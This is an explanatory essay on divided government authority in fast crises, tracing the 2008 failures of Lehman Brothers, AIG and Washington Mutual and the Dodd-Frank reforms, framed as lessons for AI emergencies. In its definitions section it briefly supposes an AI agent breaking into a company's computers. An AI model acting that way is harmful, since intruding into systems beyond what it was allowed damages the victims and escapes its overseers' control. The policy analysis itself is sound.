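# Divided authority in fast crises: what the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 teach about AI emergencies

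## Why authority is divided, and what that does in a fast crisis

Under divided authority, several public bodies share responsibility for one problem and none of them can decide for the rest. In ordinary times they can take months to settle who does what. They did not have months in September 2008, when large American financial firms failed within days of one another, or in the first weeks of COVID-19. The first comparable emergencies in artificial intelligence (AI) came in 2026.

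In 2011, President Obama joked to Congress that the Interior Department is in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department is in charge of them in salt water. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) opens with the joke and finds divided authority in virtually every field of US regulation. Farhang and Yaver (2016), cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, found that the average law gives power to almost three executive agencies.

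Five more terms describe how such arrangements work and where they break.

- A gap is a part of the problem that no body has the legal power or duty to deal with. Before 2010, for instance, some financial firms that were not banks escaped federal regulation.
- An overlap is a part of the problem that two or more bodies may deal with, so that each can delay or contradict the other. The US securities regulator and the US futures regulator have both claimed authority over futures contracts on securities.
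- A handoff is the passing of information or responsibility from one body to another, as when a Coast Guard inspector finds a fault on an offshore oil rig and reports it to the bureau that regulates the drilling.
- A lead agency is the body that directs the others in a given kind of emergency. A Dutch law of 2010 gives that part to the mayor of the largest city in each region, as Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers report in *The Politics of Crisis Management in the Netherlands* (2024).
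- A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that opens an emergency power or starts a duty to act. A US agency must write an environmental impact statement, for example, once it plans a major action that would significantly affect the environment.

Terms for divided authority vary. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, sorts cases into fragmentation, overlap and duplication. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* requires only similar goals, activities or beneficiaries for an overlap. All three categories involve two or more agencies in the same field, so an auditor who looks only for them will miss a gap, where there is no agency at all.

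### Why governments divide authority

Lawmakers most readily cite expertise as the reason for dividing authority. Fifteen federal agencies have a role in American food safety. The Food and Drug Administration sets standards for most foods, the Department of Agriculture sets them for meat, poultry and processed eggs, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits pesticide residues. Each has expertise the others lack. GAO nonetheless concluded in 2008 that inconsistent oversight and poor coordination added to the risk.

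Bargaining explains other cases. Freeman and Rossi apply a bargaining model to car emissions. The president, the House and the Senate each want a different mix of clean air and protection for established carmakers, and each will accept only a result it prefers to the status quo. Left alone, EPA would choose a rule too strict for all three to accept, and the road-safety agency would choose one too easy on the carmakers. If the two agencies must agree on a rule, it will probably fall in the middle, within the range all three lawmakers can accept, so the lawmakers give the job to both. Freeman and Rossi add that the model explains only why lawmakers would strike this deal and doesn't guarantee how the agencies will then behave.

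A third reason to divide authority is to check power. An industry that wants a friendly regulator has to win over two agencies instead of one, and if one agency fails to enforce the rules, the other may still catch the violation. Sometimes separation is the whole purpose, as in the US, where one body writes workplace safety rules and inspects factories and another hears employers' appeals, so that neither judges a case it brought itself.

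A federal constitution also divides authority between the national government and the states, to restrain the national government and leave local matters to people who know them. Freeman and Rossi's study covers only federal agencies, as the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS, 2012) noted when it drafted recommendations from their work. This limit matters in emergencies because state governments may hold much of the power to close, search or quarantine.

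Some of the overlaps were unplanned. Successive Congresses add new duties to old ones, and courts add more. The Supreme Court's 2007 ruling that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases made EPA's work on car exhausts overlap with the road-safety agency's work on fuel economy. Planned and unplanned overlaps both last because congressional committees guard the agencies they oversee, and the agencies guard their budgets. Freeman and Rossi think later repairs are more likely to succeed where the division was an accident or a compromise than where committee members built it to serve their constituents.

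### One command or several bodies

In *The Crisis Approach*, Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers (2017) use the word "crisis" only for the phase when people see a grave threat and can still limit the harm. Such a crisis combines threat, urgency and uncertainty, so officials must decide immediately, with incomplete or wrong information about causes and consequences.

That definition suits AI well. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent asked to repair a program, for example, can read and change the files, run the tests and try again without a person approving each step. A capability jump occurs when a new model can do something dangerous that earlier models could not, such as find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. An AI emergency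 is an AI incident or a capability jump that needs a public response within hours or days. When an agent breaks into a company's computers, there is a victim and a crime scene, but a capability jump may have neither, and the authorities then have to act on a test result.

People who favour a single command start from urgency. Each body that must consent adds a handoff, and the threat grows during each one. Officials used to fairness and procedure must suddenly improvise, and agencies with different methods compete to help, a pattern so common that disaster researchers call it the "battle of the Samaritans". A single commander can settle such disputes by order. *Governing the Pandemic* (Boin, McConnell and 't Hart, 2021) traces the idea of a single command to the Roman dictators, who held absolute power for a limited period, and observes that most countries still have some legal means of moving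 power to a few officials in an emergency.

Their evidence from the first year of COVID-19 partly supports this view. Governments that had centralized decisions could use the full range of rewards and penalties to make agencies, local governments and businesses keep to a lockdown, while others had to rely more on persuasion. But complete centralization did not last. Mayors and governors tired of enforcing unpopular orders that they had not written, and economic and social ministries pushed their way into decisions that health officials had made alone. In France, rigid central procedures contributed to important failures. Australia, a federation, suppressed the virus, but Canada and Germany, also federations, did not. Writing in January 2021, Boin and his co-authors left open whether centralizing had raised governments' capacity to act. Their finding that central control does not last matters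 less in a four-day emergency than in a pandemic that goes on for years.

Another worry is what happens to the powers after the crisis. Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers call the belief that a crisis goes better with power concentrated at the top the "centralization reflex", and they point out that this belief gives leaders who want more power a motive to call things crises. After the attacks of September 2001 and two political murders at home, the Dutch government created a national coordinator for counterterrorism. Within a few years the post also covered public order and other safety matters.

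The opposite view is that, under uncertainty, several bodies can catch one another's mistakes. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in a 1969 essay, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), that an organization with only the minimum number of parts would have no means of detecting error. Jonathan Bendor's 1985 book *Parallel Systems* compares overlapping agencies to the spare components that engineers build into machines because they expect some to fail. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows the danger that both had in mind. The operators misread a warning and applied the remedy for a fault the plant did not have, which made matters worse, and they applied it again when the trouble persisted. They escaped disaster only because someone finally worked out what was wrong. An undisputed commander with a mistaken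 diagnosis would have done the same harm, probably sooner.

Much depends on whether the law lets each agency act alone or requires them to agree. Suppose that each of two agencies independently has a 90 per cent chance of acting correctly and in time. If either may act alone, both fail in only one case in a hundred. If both must agree, the chance of timely action falls to 81 per cent, and with four such agencies it falls to about 66 per cent. Freeman and Rossi single out joint approval as the arrangement with the most severe problems, because any one agency can block the rest. But joint approval also guards against rash action.

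The calculation for parallel powers also assumes that the agencies fail independently, and often they do not. Two agencies may rely on the same faulty report. Unlike spare parts in an aircraft, they may also slacken because each assumes that the other is watching. The legal scholar Jason Marisam, whom Freeman and Rossi cite, argues that such abdication is the most common result when Congress gives two agencies the same task.

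Merging the agencies would not settle their disputes over authority. The Department of Homeland Security took in units from more than forty agencies after 2001, yet disputes over drug trafficking and immigration persisted, and GAO warned in 2009 that unclear roles in drug cases could endanger officers. Freeman and Rossi conclude that mergers tend to move disputes between agencies inside a single agency. A merger also needs a rare political opportunity. In their 2003 article *Public Leadership in Times of Crisis*, Boin and 't Hart caution that crises create less room for reform than people commonly believe.

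Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers propose a middle course in which central officials should hold back while local networks cope, and take charge if the parties clash or the emergency overwhelms them. That is sensible when there is time to watch. In a fast crisis, somebody must judge when central officials should take over, and the clashing parties are badly placed to do it. A trigger set in advance removes the need for that judgement, but its drafters have to foresee the kind of event. They can do so for floods and hurricanes, which follow familiar patterns. Written plans help less with a new kind of threat, and if nobody thought to write a trigger for it, officials still have to judge when to take charge.

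### Five steps, five questions

The two views are easier to weigh if one splits a crisis response into steps. Someone notices, someone is told, someone decides whose problem it is, someone with legal power acts, and someone answers for it. Divided authority can do harm at any of these steps and can help at some of them.

Having many people watching helps most with noticing a crisis. Few crises begin with an obvious event, and beforehand the signals that matter look like all the others. Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers say that spotting them takes experienced operators, and organizations that act on faint signals and forgive false alarms. The person who notices may work for a private firm, as the reactor operators did, and then someone has to pass the signal on before any public body can use it.

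Information sharing depends on law as well as goodwill. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* summarizes research finding that some US statutes say an agency "may consult" another, while others require it to, and that most joint policy work among agencies is voluntary. Officials who know each other may share a lot of information out of habit. But an agency that has never dealt with a firm and has no power to compel an answer can only request information from it.

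The next question is who is responsible for the problem. Several bodies claim it if their responsibilities overlap, and nobody does if it falls in a gap between them. The body identified may understand the problem but have no legal power over it, and officials then have to find one that can issue an order, close a firm or spend money.

Officials have to answer for the outcome only after a crisis, but they think about it from the start. Knowing they will have to explain a failure to act gives them a reason to act. Divided authority weakens that reason, because members of Congress can take credit for what goes well and blame agencies they do not oversee for what goes badly. *Congress's Agency Coordination* (Shah 2018) warns that laws forcing agencies to work together may make it even less clear who is responsible. If the responsible body fails during the emergency, a later inquiry comes too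 late to help, so another body must be able to step in.

From these steps come five questions that apply equally to a bank failure, an epidemic and an AI emergency.

1. Who saw it first? The answer is a name and a date, whether of a public body or a private one.
2. Who could demand information? A body that could compel an answer counts here, and one that had to rely on a favour does not.
3. Who had the power to act? This means a legal power in force on the day. Influence and good advice fall short of it.
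4. How long did each handoff take? The clock starts when one body knows and stops when the next one knows or accepts responsibility.
5. What backstop existed? A backstop is another body or another power, ready for use if the first one failed or refused.

If most of the time was lost between bodies that each knew enough to act, the case for a single command is stronger. If only one body had the information or the power and it got the decision wrong, a single command would have repeated the error, and the response needed a second body that could overrule or bypass the first.

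## September 2008: Lehman Brothers, AIG and Washington Mutual

Within eleven days in September 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the US government agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer American International Group (AIG), and federal regulators closed the savings bank Washington Mutual and sold it. All three had lost heavily on mortgages when house prices fell and were running out of cash. Officials treated the firms differently partly because they had different legal powers over an investment bank, an insurance group and a savings bank.

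No agency supervised the financial system as a whole. Each regulator's authority depended on the type of company, and a single large group could own several types.

| Body | What it oversaw in 2008 | What it could do when a firm was failing |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank | Companies that owned banks, and some banks | Lend, in an emergency even to firms that were not banks |
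| Treasury Department | No firms itself, though the thrift supervisor was part of it | Persuade others, and ask Congress for money |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities brokers and, with their consent, the groups that owned the largest ones | Nothing that would keep a group alive or take it over |
| Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | Savings banks, or "thrifts", and companies that owned them | Close a thrift |
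| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Insured banks and thrifts, for many of them only as a second supervisor | Take over a closed bank or thrift and sell it |
| State insurance regulators | Insurance companies, but not their parent groups | Stop an insurer from sending cash to its parent |

OTS was the youngest and weakest of the federal bodies. Congress created it in 1989 after the savings and loan crisis, according to the Senate investigators' report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, and most of its funding came from fees paid by the thrifts it supervised.

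Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson led the government's response in public. Ben Bernanke chaired the Fed, Timothy Geithner ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which deals with Wall Street, and Christopher Cox chaired the SEC. None of the three worked for Paulson, and he had no legal authority over the Fed's lending.

### Lehman Brothers: no power to close it

The SEC had legal authority over Lehman's brokerage business but supervised the group as a whole only through a voluntary programme. It set up the programme in 2004 for investment banking groups whose structure left them without a legal supervisor, according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*. Firms could leave at any time. SEC chairman Cox closed the programme eleven days after Lehman's bankruptcy. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he argued that the freedom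 to withdraw had weakened it from the start and concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work".

Meanwhile, the Fed had become a second supervisor, though no law gave it that role. In March 2008 a run brought down Bear Stearns, a smaller investment bank, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with the help of a Fed loan. The Fed then opened a lending facility for the remaining investment banks and posted a monitor at Lehman. SEC staff cared most about liquidity, the cash a firm can raise at short notice, while Fed staff put more weight on capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. According to *September 2008*, the Lehman chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, Erik Sirri, who headed the SEC's trading division, thought the Fed's view had prevailed because the Fed had the money.

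The danger to Lehman was easy to see. After Bear Stearns collapsed, the Fed's vice chairman told Bernanke that some investors thought Lehman's failure was only a matter of time. According to a chronology by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), Phillip Swagel, a senior Treasury economist, complained in an April email that Lehman was packaging loans it could not sell so that it could borrow against them at the Fed. In June, regulators tested whether Lehman could survive if lenders withdrew and found that it would run short of cash.

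Officials knew much less about what a failure would do to everyone else. Lehman had a vast number of derivatives, private contracts whose value depends on other assets, and no regulator knew who would be owed how much if it failed. In August Patrick Parkinson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, tried to find out. New York Fed officials told him that an earlier request to Lehman had "caused a stir". They were "very reluctant" to ask for the actual contracts because doing so would send a "huge negative signal". Parkinson did not circulate a draft of a letter to Lehman's chief executive until September, and events overtook it within days.

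The reluctance was reasonable, since lenders might have run if they had heard that the Fed was asking about a possible Lehman failure. But officials faced that risk only because they had waited so long. If every large dealer had been filing the same information each quarter, lenders would have had no reason to see a request as a sign of trouble.

Lehman's shares plunged on Tuesday 9 September on the news that a Korean state bank would not invest in the firm. The following night a New York Fed official circulated a plan to bring together the firms that would lose most if Lehman failed and give them until markets opened in Asia, on Sunday night in New York, to produce a rescue. The plan advised officials to decide how much public money they would put in and to keep the figure from the bankers. On Friday evening Paulson gathered the heads of the big Wall Street firms at the New York Fed and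 told them, as its general counsel Tom Baxter recalled, that the government would contribute "not a penny". Rodgin Cohen, a lawyer for Lehman, thought this was a bluff, and the plan's advice to keep the figure secret suggests he had some grounds.

Bank of America examined Lehman's books, decided that Lehman had overvalued its assets and refused to buy the firm without government help. It bought another investment bank, Merrill Lynch, that weekend instead. By Saturday night the only remaining potential buyer, the British bank Barclays, was ready to buy most of Lehman, with the Wall Street firms financing the assets it did not want.

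Barclays' deal to buy Lehman failed over a guarantee. Other firms would keep trading with Lehman between the announcement and completion of the sale only if someone guaranteed its debts. The New York Fed insisted that Barclays do so, as JPMorgan had done for Bear Stearns. British rules required Barclays' shareholders to vote on such a guarantee, which would take weeks, unless the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the British financial regulator, waived the vote.

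Geithner asked the FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, for a waiver on Sunday. The FSA replied that a waiver would be unprecedented, that it had heard of the guarantee only on Saturday night, and that Barclays did not want the obligation. McCarthy proposed that the New York Fed give the guarantee. Paulson refused, because the Fed would be left with an insolvent bank if Barclays' shareholders then voted against the purchase. According to CNNMoney, Paulson called in Lehman's president at about 9.45 that morning and told him the deal was off.

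British and American officials disagree about whose fault this was. Baxter said that Barclays had known about the guarantee all along, and he blamed the British government's discomfort. But Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said in the Taipei Times (2009) that he and Barclays' chief executive had agreed on the Saturday that no deal was possible without American financial backing. Authority was also divided within Britain. Channel 4 News' *How Britain could have saved Lehman Brothers* reported that Alistair Darling, the finance minister, had told Paulson it was a matter for the FSA. Yet Darling later told an interviewer that he had vetoed the purchase himself. He did not want British taxpayers to be liable for an American bank that no American bank would buy.

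Better communication would have revealed this disagreement earlier but not resolved it. New York Fed officials had known since March that a buyer would have to give a guarantee, and the FSA could have objected in August. But each government wanted the other's taxpayers to carry the risk, and nobody had authority over both governments.

Resolution means that a public authority closes, sells or winds down a failing financial firm outside ordinary bankruptcy. The FDIC could do this for an ordinary bank, but no American authority could do it for an investment bank such as Lehman. Officials wanted Lehman to file for bankruptcy before markets opened on Monday, but they could not order it to. On Sunday evening Cox and Baxter telephoned Lehman's board, and the directors asked whether the government was directing them to file. Cox and Baxter conferred and answered that the decision belonged to the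 board. When the directors asked again, the two officials conferred again and said that the government had already made its position clear.

Lehman filed for bankruptcy at 1.45 on Monday morning, 15 September, with liabilities of $613 billion. GlobalCapital's *"Once in a century event" as Lehman closes its door for good* called it the largest bankruptcy in US history. Lehman's trading partners could now cancel their contracts and seize the collateral they held. Subsidiaries abroad went into separate proceedings under foreign law.

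The panic spread through firms that had lent to Lehman. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund whose investors expected to get back every dollar they put in, held Lehman debt that was now worthless. On Tuesday it announced that it could not pay them in full. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Crisis and Panic* describes how investors then pulled their money from similar funds that held no Lehman debt. Those funds stopped buying the short-term debt that large companies use to meet payrolls. The run slowed only after Friday 19 September, when the Treasury guaranteed the funds and the Fed began lending to banks that bought their assets.

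### Could the Fed lawfully have saved Lehman?

The disputed power comes from section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. In 2008, this section allowed the Fed, in "unusual and exigent circumstances", to lend to companies that were not banks. The loan had to be "secured to the satisfaction of the Federal Reserve bank", meaning the regional bank that made it. Congress has since narrowed this power.

Bernanke told the inquiry that this condition ruled out a loan to Lehman. The Fed could not lend without a reasonable expectation of repayment, and Lehman did not have enough collateral to borrow what it needed to survive the run. He said the money would have gone to departing creditors, the firm would have failed anyway, and taxpayers would have lost tens of billions of dollars. In testimony quoted in Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis* (2018), he said that officials could have saved Lehman only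 "by breaking the law".

The economist Laurence Ball spent years checking this claim against emails, interviews and documents from the inquiry and from Lehman's bankruptcy court. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, Ball (2016) rejects it. He argues that the Fed did have the authority, because Lehman had enough security for a loan that would have prevented its sudden bankruptcy, and that doubts about authority were not what stopped officials from lending. In a later book chapter, *Fed Discussions of Collateral and Liquidity Support*, Ball (2018) found that before the bankruptcy officials discussed lending to Lehman at length but hardly mentioned legal authority or whether Lehman's security was adequate.

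The Commission concluded that officials had several reasons for not rescuing Lehman, including the lack of a buyer, fear of the political reaction and a mistaken belief that the damage would be manageable, and that they brought in the legal argument afterwards. Days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke gave Congress an explanation other than the legal one, saying that investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure. John Thain, who ran Merrill Lynch and was in the building that weekend, said he had heard officials say they wouldn't rescue Lehman, but never that they couldn't. The Fed gave the Commission no written analysis showing that Lehman lacked security, and the Fed's general counsel, Scott Alvarez, thought that requiring full security for section 13(3) loans would defeat the section's purpose.

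Whether a loan would have worked is much less certain. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, a reply to Ball by fellow economists, questions whether Lehman was solvent, whether the Fed could lend to an insolvent firm, and whether a loan would have limited the crisis. Lehman's solvency depends on how one values its property holdings. None of the bankers who examined them that weekend believed Lehman's figure, and Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said years later that he could not tell whether the firm had been solvent. He also thought that saving Lehman would have changed the course of the panic but not prevented it.

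Legal scholars also disagree. In an exchange that Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…* reprints, one side calls the idea of a legal barrier "pure spin", because the section gave the Fed broad discretion and left no obvious way to challenge a loan in court. That argument is strong up to a point, since a test that the lender applies to its own satisfaction rarely forbids a loan the lender wants to make. But under the same test, a Reserve Bank that honestly expected to lose money had to refuse.

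Ball's point about the missing paperwork is harder to answer. That same weekend, New York Fed staff wrote memos on the pros and cons of lending to AIG, and a few days earlier a senior official had objected that another rescue would encourage recklessness and damage the Fed's reputation. If officials had believed that a loan to Lehman was unlawful, somebody would probably have written that down too. The evidence therefore suggests that officials decided against a loan for other reasons, though it does not show that a loan would have saved the firm.

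Ball, quoted in *Could the Fed have Rescued Lehman Brothers?*, calls Treasury Secretary Paulson the primary decision maker in the choice not to rescue Lehman, even though the legal power belonged to the Fed. Paulson had come to lead the other agencies without legal authority to do so, and the Fed could later attribute a choice that was largely his to limits on its own powers.

### AIG: swaps outside the regulators' view

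AIG held more than a trillion dollars in assets, but most of its cash belonged to its insurance companies. State regulators, who had to protect policyholders, did not let the insurers send that cash freely to the parent company. AIG's trouble came mainly from AIG Financial Products, a non-insurance subsidiary that did much of its business in London.

AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps. The buyer of a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to pay out if a particular debt, such as a security built from mortgages, goes bad. It works like an insurance policy, except that the buyer doesn't have to own the debt. AIG's parent company guaranteed the swaps. AIG set aside no reserves against them, but the contracts required it to hand over cash as collateral if the debts lost value or if the rating agencies downgraded AIG itself. A downgrade would therefore bring huge demands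 for cash when AIG was least able to borrow.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008* chapter on AIG explains that state insurance regulators could do nothing about these sales because the deregulation of privately traded derivatives had barred them from treating the swaps as insurance. If the swaps had counted as insurance, AIG would have had to hold reserves. The same deregulation removed most federal oversight of the swaps. This was a gap in the strict sense, since no regulator had the power to set limits on them.

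The company that sold them did have a supervisor. AIG owned a federally insured thrift, which brought the whole group under OTS. Mike Finn, a regional director at OTS, argued that the agency's authority existed only to protect that thrift. But European law required foreign financial groups to have a home-country supervisor for the whole group, and OTS had campaigned to be recognized in that role for AIG, promising continuous reviews of the company and its subsidiaries. John Reich, who ran OTS until early 2009, told the Commission that he had never been sure what authority the agency had over Financial Products, and that the unit had slipped through a regulatory gap.

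OTS's conduct weakens this defence. Its examiners briefly reviewed the swaps in July 2007, a week before the investment bank Goldman Sachs first demanded cash from AIG under them. They judged the risk too small to measure and postponed a fuller review until the following year, citing a lack of time and staff. In February 2008 AIG reported billions of dollars of losses and serious weaknesses in the way it valued the swaps. OTS began its full review that September, ten days before AIG went to the Fed for help, and finished in October. Reich later compared OTS's role at AIG to that of "a gnat on an elephant". The Commission found that OTS had the authority to act but lacked the capability and did not understand its duty. For a company of AIG's size, this had much the same effect as a gap in regulation.

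Some of the losses arose inside regulated companies. AIG's insurers lent out securities in return for cash, which they invested in mortgage-related assets that then fell in value. State regulators had been trying to reduce the risk, but by late August the parent company had to send billions to cover the shortfall. Peirce, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, therefore attributes AIG's difficulties to its "multifaceted exposure" to mortgage securities.

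New York Fed officials began studying AIG in August, though they had no duty to supervise it. When they met OTS that month, OTS staff said they were "generally comfortable" with AIG's liquidity and confident that the firm could raise money if necessary. The Fed's analysts disagreed, and by early September one of them was calling AIG's position "precarious". Their judgement was better than the responsible supervisor's, but they had no power to make AIG act.

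On Friday 12 September, while Paulson was meeting the bankers about Lehman at the New York Fed, AIG's executives came to the same building and asked how to get a section 13(3) loan. Their treasurer expected the company to run out of cash within days. When Citigroup's chief executive asked the Lehman meeting whether it would also discuss AIG, Geithner answered, "Let's focus on Lehman."

Over the weekend Eric Dinallo, New York's insurance superintendent, worked on a deal that would let AIG's insurers lend money to the parent. Christopher Flowers, a private investor, proposed a joint purchase with the German insurer Allianz, but AIG's board dismissed it. Robert Willumstad, AIG's chief executive, said that every other possible deal depended on government help, which officials had told him not to expect. Fed staff were meanwhile considering a loan to AIG. They warned in one memo that a failure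 would leave European banks without the protection they had bought from AIG, but that lending to AIG after refusing Lehman would look "incoherent".

Lehman's bankruptcy ended the hope of a private rescue of AIG. On Monday the Fed asked JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs to assemble a group of banks to lend to AIG, but Baxter recalled that the banks decided to protect themselves once Lehman had filed. That afternoon all three rating agencies downgraded AIG, which set off the feared demands for cash.

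The Federal Reserve Board then invoked section 13(3), as it had for Bear Stearns, and on Tuesday 16 September the Fed offered AIG a loan of up to $85 billion. The two-year loan carried interest 8.5 percentage points above the rate at which banks lent to one another, and the government took a 79.9 per cent stake in the company. The Fed accepted as security the assets of the parent and its main unregulated subsidiaries, and the shares of almost all its regulated insurers.

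Officials could point to that security as the main difference from Lehman. AIG's insurers were working businesses with real value, while there was little confidence in Lehman's assets. But the Fed lent to AIG even though its staff told the interest-rate committee that the company's solvency was unclear. Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, complained that his firm could have pledged whole businesses too. In the Commission's view, refusing to rescue Lehman between the rescues of Bear Stearns and AIG added to the panic, because investors could not tell which firm the government would save next.

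The loan was too small, and public commitments to AIG eventually reached $182 billion. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored the government's bailout fund for Congress, examined the decision in *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (June 2010). The panel thought officials should have acted earlier and tried harder to arrange a private rescue. City AM's *US watchdog panel slams AIG bailout* reported that the panel criticized the New York Fed for leaving that effort to just two banks. According to Luhby's *AIG bailout spared Wall Street, watchdog says* (2010), the panel also found that the government could have pressed AIG's creditors and trading partners to share the cost, but instead ensured that all of them would be paid in full. The Treasury replied that officials had only hours to decide.

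The Treasury's answer is fair for Tuesday but weaker for August, when the New York Fed already had its analysts' warnings, and for the weekend, when banks that might have lent had not yet seen Lehman fail. After the rescue, Geithner called Reich and, in foul language, blamed OTS for the mess it had left him.

### Washington Mutual: a long dispute and a quick sale

Washington Mutual, or WaMu, had about $300 billion in assets and was the largest institution OTS supervised. Its fees made up 12 to 15 per cent of OTS's revenue from the industry. Financial Planning reported that Reich called WaMu's chief executive his "largest constituent, asset-wise" in a 2007 email.

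OTS examiners found the problems at WaMu. From 2005 the bank had moved into riskier mortgages, and it accepted borrowers' word on their income for about 90 per cent of its home equity loans. Fourteen WaMu employees oversaw more than 34,000 outside brokers. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) counted 545 findings by OTS examiners between 2003 and 2008. But OTS relied largely on WaMu's own system to track whether the bank had fixed them, and in 2008 it used only informal measures to get WaMu to repair its lending and finances.

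American bank supervisors rate each bank from 1 (sound in every respect) to 5 (the worst). OTS gave WaMu a 2, "fundamentally sound", every year from 2001 to 2007. The inspectors general found this difficult to understand, given how often the same faults recurred. The FDIC would have to pay if WaMu failed, yet its rules tied the bank's insurance premium largely to the primary supervisor's rating and the bank's capital. Partly for that reason, and partly because of credits from Congress, WaMu paid only $51 million of the $215.6 million in premiums assessed for 2003 to 2008.

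The FDIC's own monitoring had found rising risk at WaMu, but to examine the bank, the FDIC had to ask OTS under an agreement among the federal bank supervisors and show that the bank already posed a high level of risk. It could not easily show that without the information it was asking for, and the inspectors general called this logic circular. The FDIC invoked its right to examine in each year from 2005 to 2008, and OTS resisted each time. OTS replied that the FDIC had not met the agreement's test and could rely on OTS's work. It eventually gave FDIC examiners more access to the bank but limited their review of the home loan files.

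In February 2008, after a quarterly loss of $1 billion, OTS lowered WaMu's rating to 3. The FDIC thought WaMu deserved a 4, the rating for a bank with unsafe practices, and pressed for it during 2008. OTS did not agree until 18 September, three days after Lehman's bankruptcy and a week before WaMu failed. By then the change could no longer affect the bank's premiums. The FDIC could legally have bypassed OTS and taken enforcement action itself, but it did not try because the procedure was too long and complicated.

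A trigger that should have forced OTS to act also failed. Under a rule called prompt corrective action, supervisors must step in when a bank's capital falls below fixed thresholds. WaMu's reported capital never fell that far, and the bank counted as "well-capitalized" until the day it closed. Capital reflects past losses, but WaMu was failing because of a run, in which depositors withdrew $16.7 billion in the eight days after Lehman's collapse. A trigger based on withdrawals would have flagged WaMu, although it might also have flagged sound banks in the same panic.

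Once OTS decided to close WaMu, the agencies acted quickly. On Thursday 25 September OTS shut the bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver, which put the FDIC in charge of the failed bank's affairs. That evening the FDIC sold WaMu to JPMorgan for $1.89 billion, at no loss to the insurance fund. The agencies did not need a court's permission, a shareholder vote or the consent of WaMu's board.

Clear legal powers were only part of the reason the sale went smoothly. FDIC officials had known about WaMu's troubles for some time and had been able to prepare, according to HousingWire. JPMorgan was already studying the bank's assets when Sheila Bair, the FDIC's chairman, asked Dimon whether he would bid. She called the next day to tell him, "It's yours." A savings bank with branches and depositors is also easier to sell in an evening than a firm with Lehman's derivatives. According to *Wall Street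 and the Financial Crisis*, WaMu's failure might have exhausted the $45 billion insurance fund if no buyer had appeared. Depositors kept access to their money, but shareholders lost heavily and JPMorgan did not take on all of WaMu's debts.

### The five questions for the three firms

| Question | Lehman Brothers | AIG | Washington Mutual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw it first? | Fed and SEC staff, from March 2008 | Goldman Sachs, which demanded cash from July 2007; among public bodies, the New York Fed in August 2008 | OTS examiners, years before the failure |
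| Who could demand information? | The SEC, though from the parent company only under the voluntary programme | OTS, and state regulators for the insurers | OTS; the FDIC needed OTS's agreement |
| Who had the power to act? | Nobody could close the group; the Fed could lend if satisfied with the security | OTS before the crisis; the Fed, as a lender, during it | OTS could close the bank and the FDIC could sell it |
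| How long did each handoff take? | The FSA heard of the guarantee on Saturday night, and the deal was dead by Sunday morning | OTS never passed on a warning; four days from AIG's request to the Fed's offer | Months for OTS to accept the FDIC's rating; one evening from closure to sale |
| What backstop existed? | Only the bankruptcy court, once the Fed declined to lend | A section 13(3) loan | The FDIC as receiver, and its insurance fund |

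In the final days, officials from different agencies could phone one another within minutes. Most of the avoidable delay came earlier. At WaMu, the FDIC spent months trying to persuade OTS to act on risks that both agencies could see. A single supervisor would have ended that dispute sooner. But if that supervisor had been OTS, WaMu would probably have kept its better rating for longer, because the pressure to lower it came from the FDIC.

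AIG shows what can happen without that second opinion. OTS was the only federal supervisor of the whole group, and its misjudgement of the swaps went uncorrected for more than a year, until analysts at the New York Fed looked at the company for reasons of their own. By contrast, the Fed, the SEC and the Treasury all understood the danger at Lehman by the summer. If Paulson had commanded all three, he could have ordered a loan, but he would still have had no legal way to take Lehman over and keep it running while he looked for a buyer.

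## What was changed after 2008: a council, and powers to close failing firms

Congress responded to the failures of 2008 with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The law created a committee of regulators to watch the whole financial system, gave the FDIC the power to close failing firms like Lehman, and restricted the lending power that the Fed had used for AIG. Congress abolished OTS but created a consumer finance bureau, which left about as many federal financial regulators as before. None of them gained authority over the rest. Britain, which had suffered a bank run a year before Lehman failed, concentrated power instead.

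### A committee that cannot give orders

The Financial Stability Oversight Council is a coordinating council, a standing committee of agency heads who keep their separate powers. By law it has ten voting members. Nine run federal bodies: the Treasury, the Fed, the FDIC, the SEC, the futures regulator, the consumer finance bureau, and the agencies that supervise national banks, credit unions, and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The tenth is an insurance expert appointed by the president, since the United States has no federal insurance regulator. Five more officials attend without a vote, including state regulators of banking, insurance and securities. According to the minutes of the council's 6 May meeting (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2026), nine voting members attended, and none was an insurance expert.

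The Treasury Secretary chairs the council, and Treasury staff prepare its work. The Secretary now has a legal mandate to coordinate the regulators, which Paulson lacked in 2008. Under this mandate, the Secretary can call meetings and set the agenda, but cannot tell the Fed or the SEC what to do.

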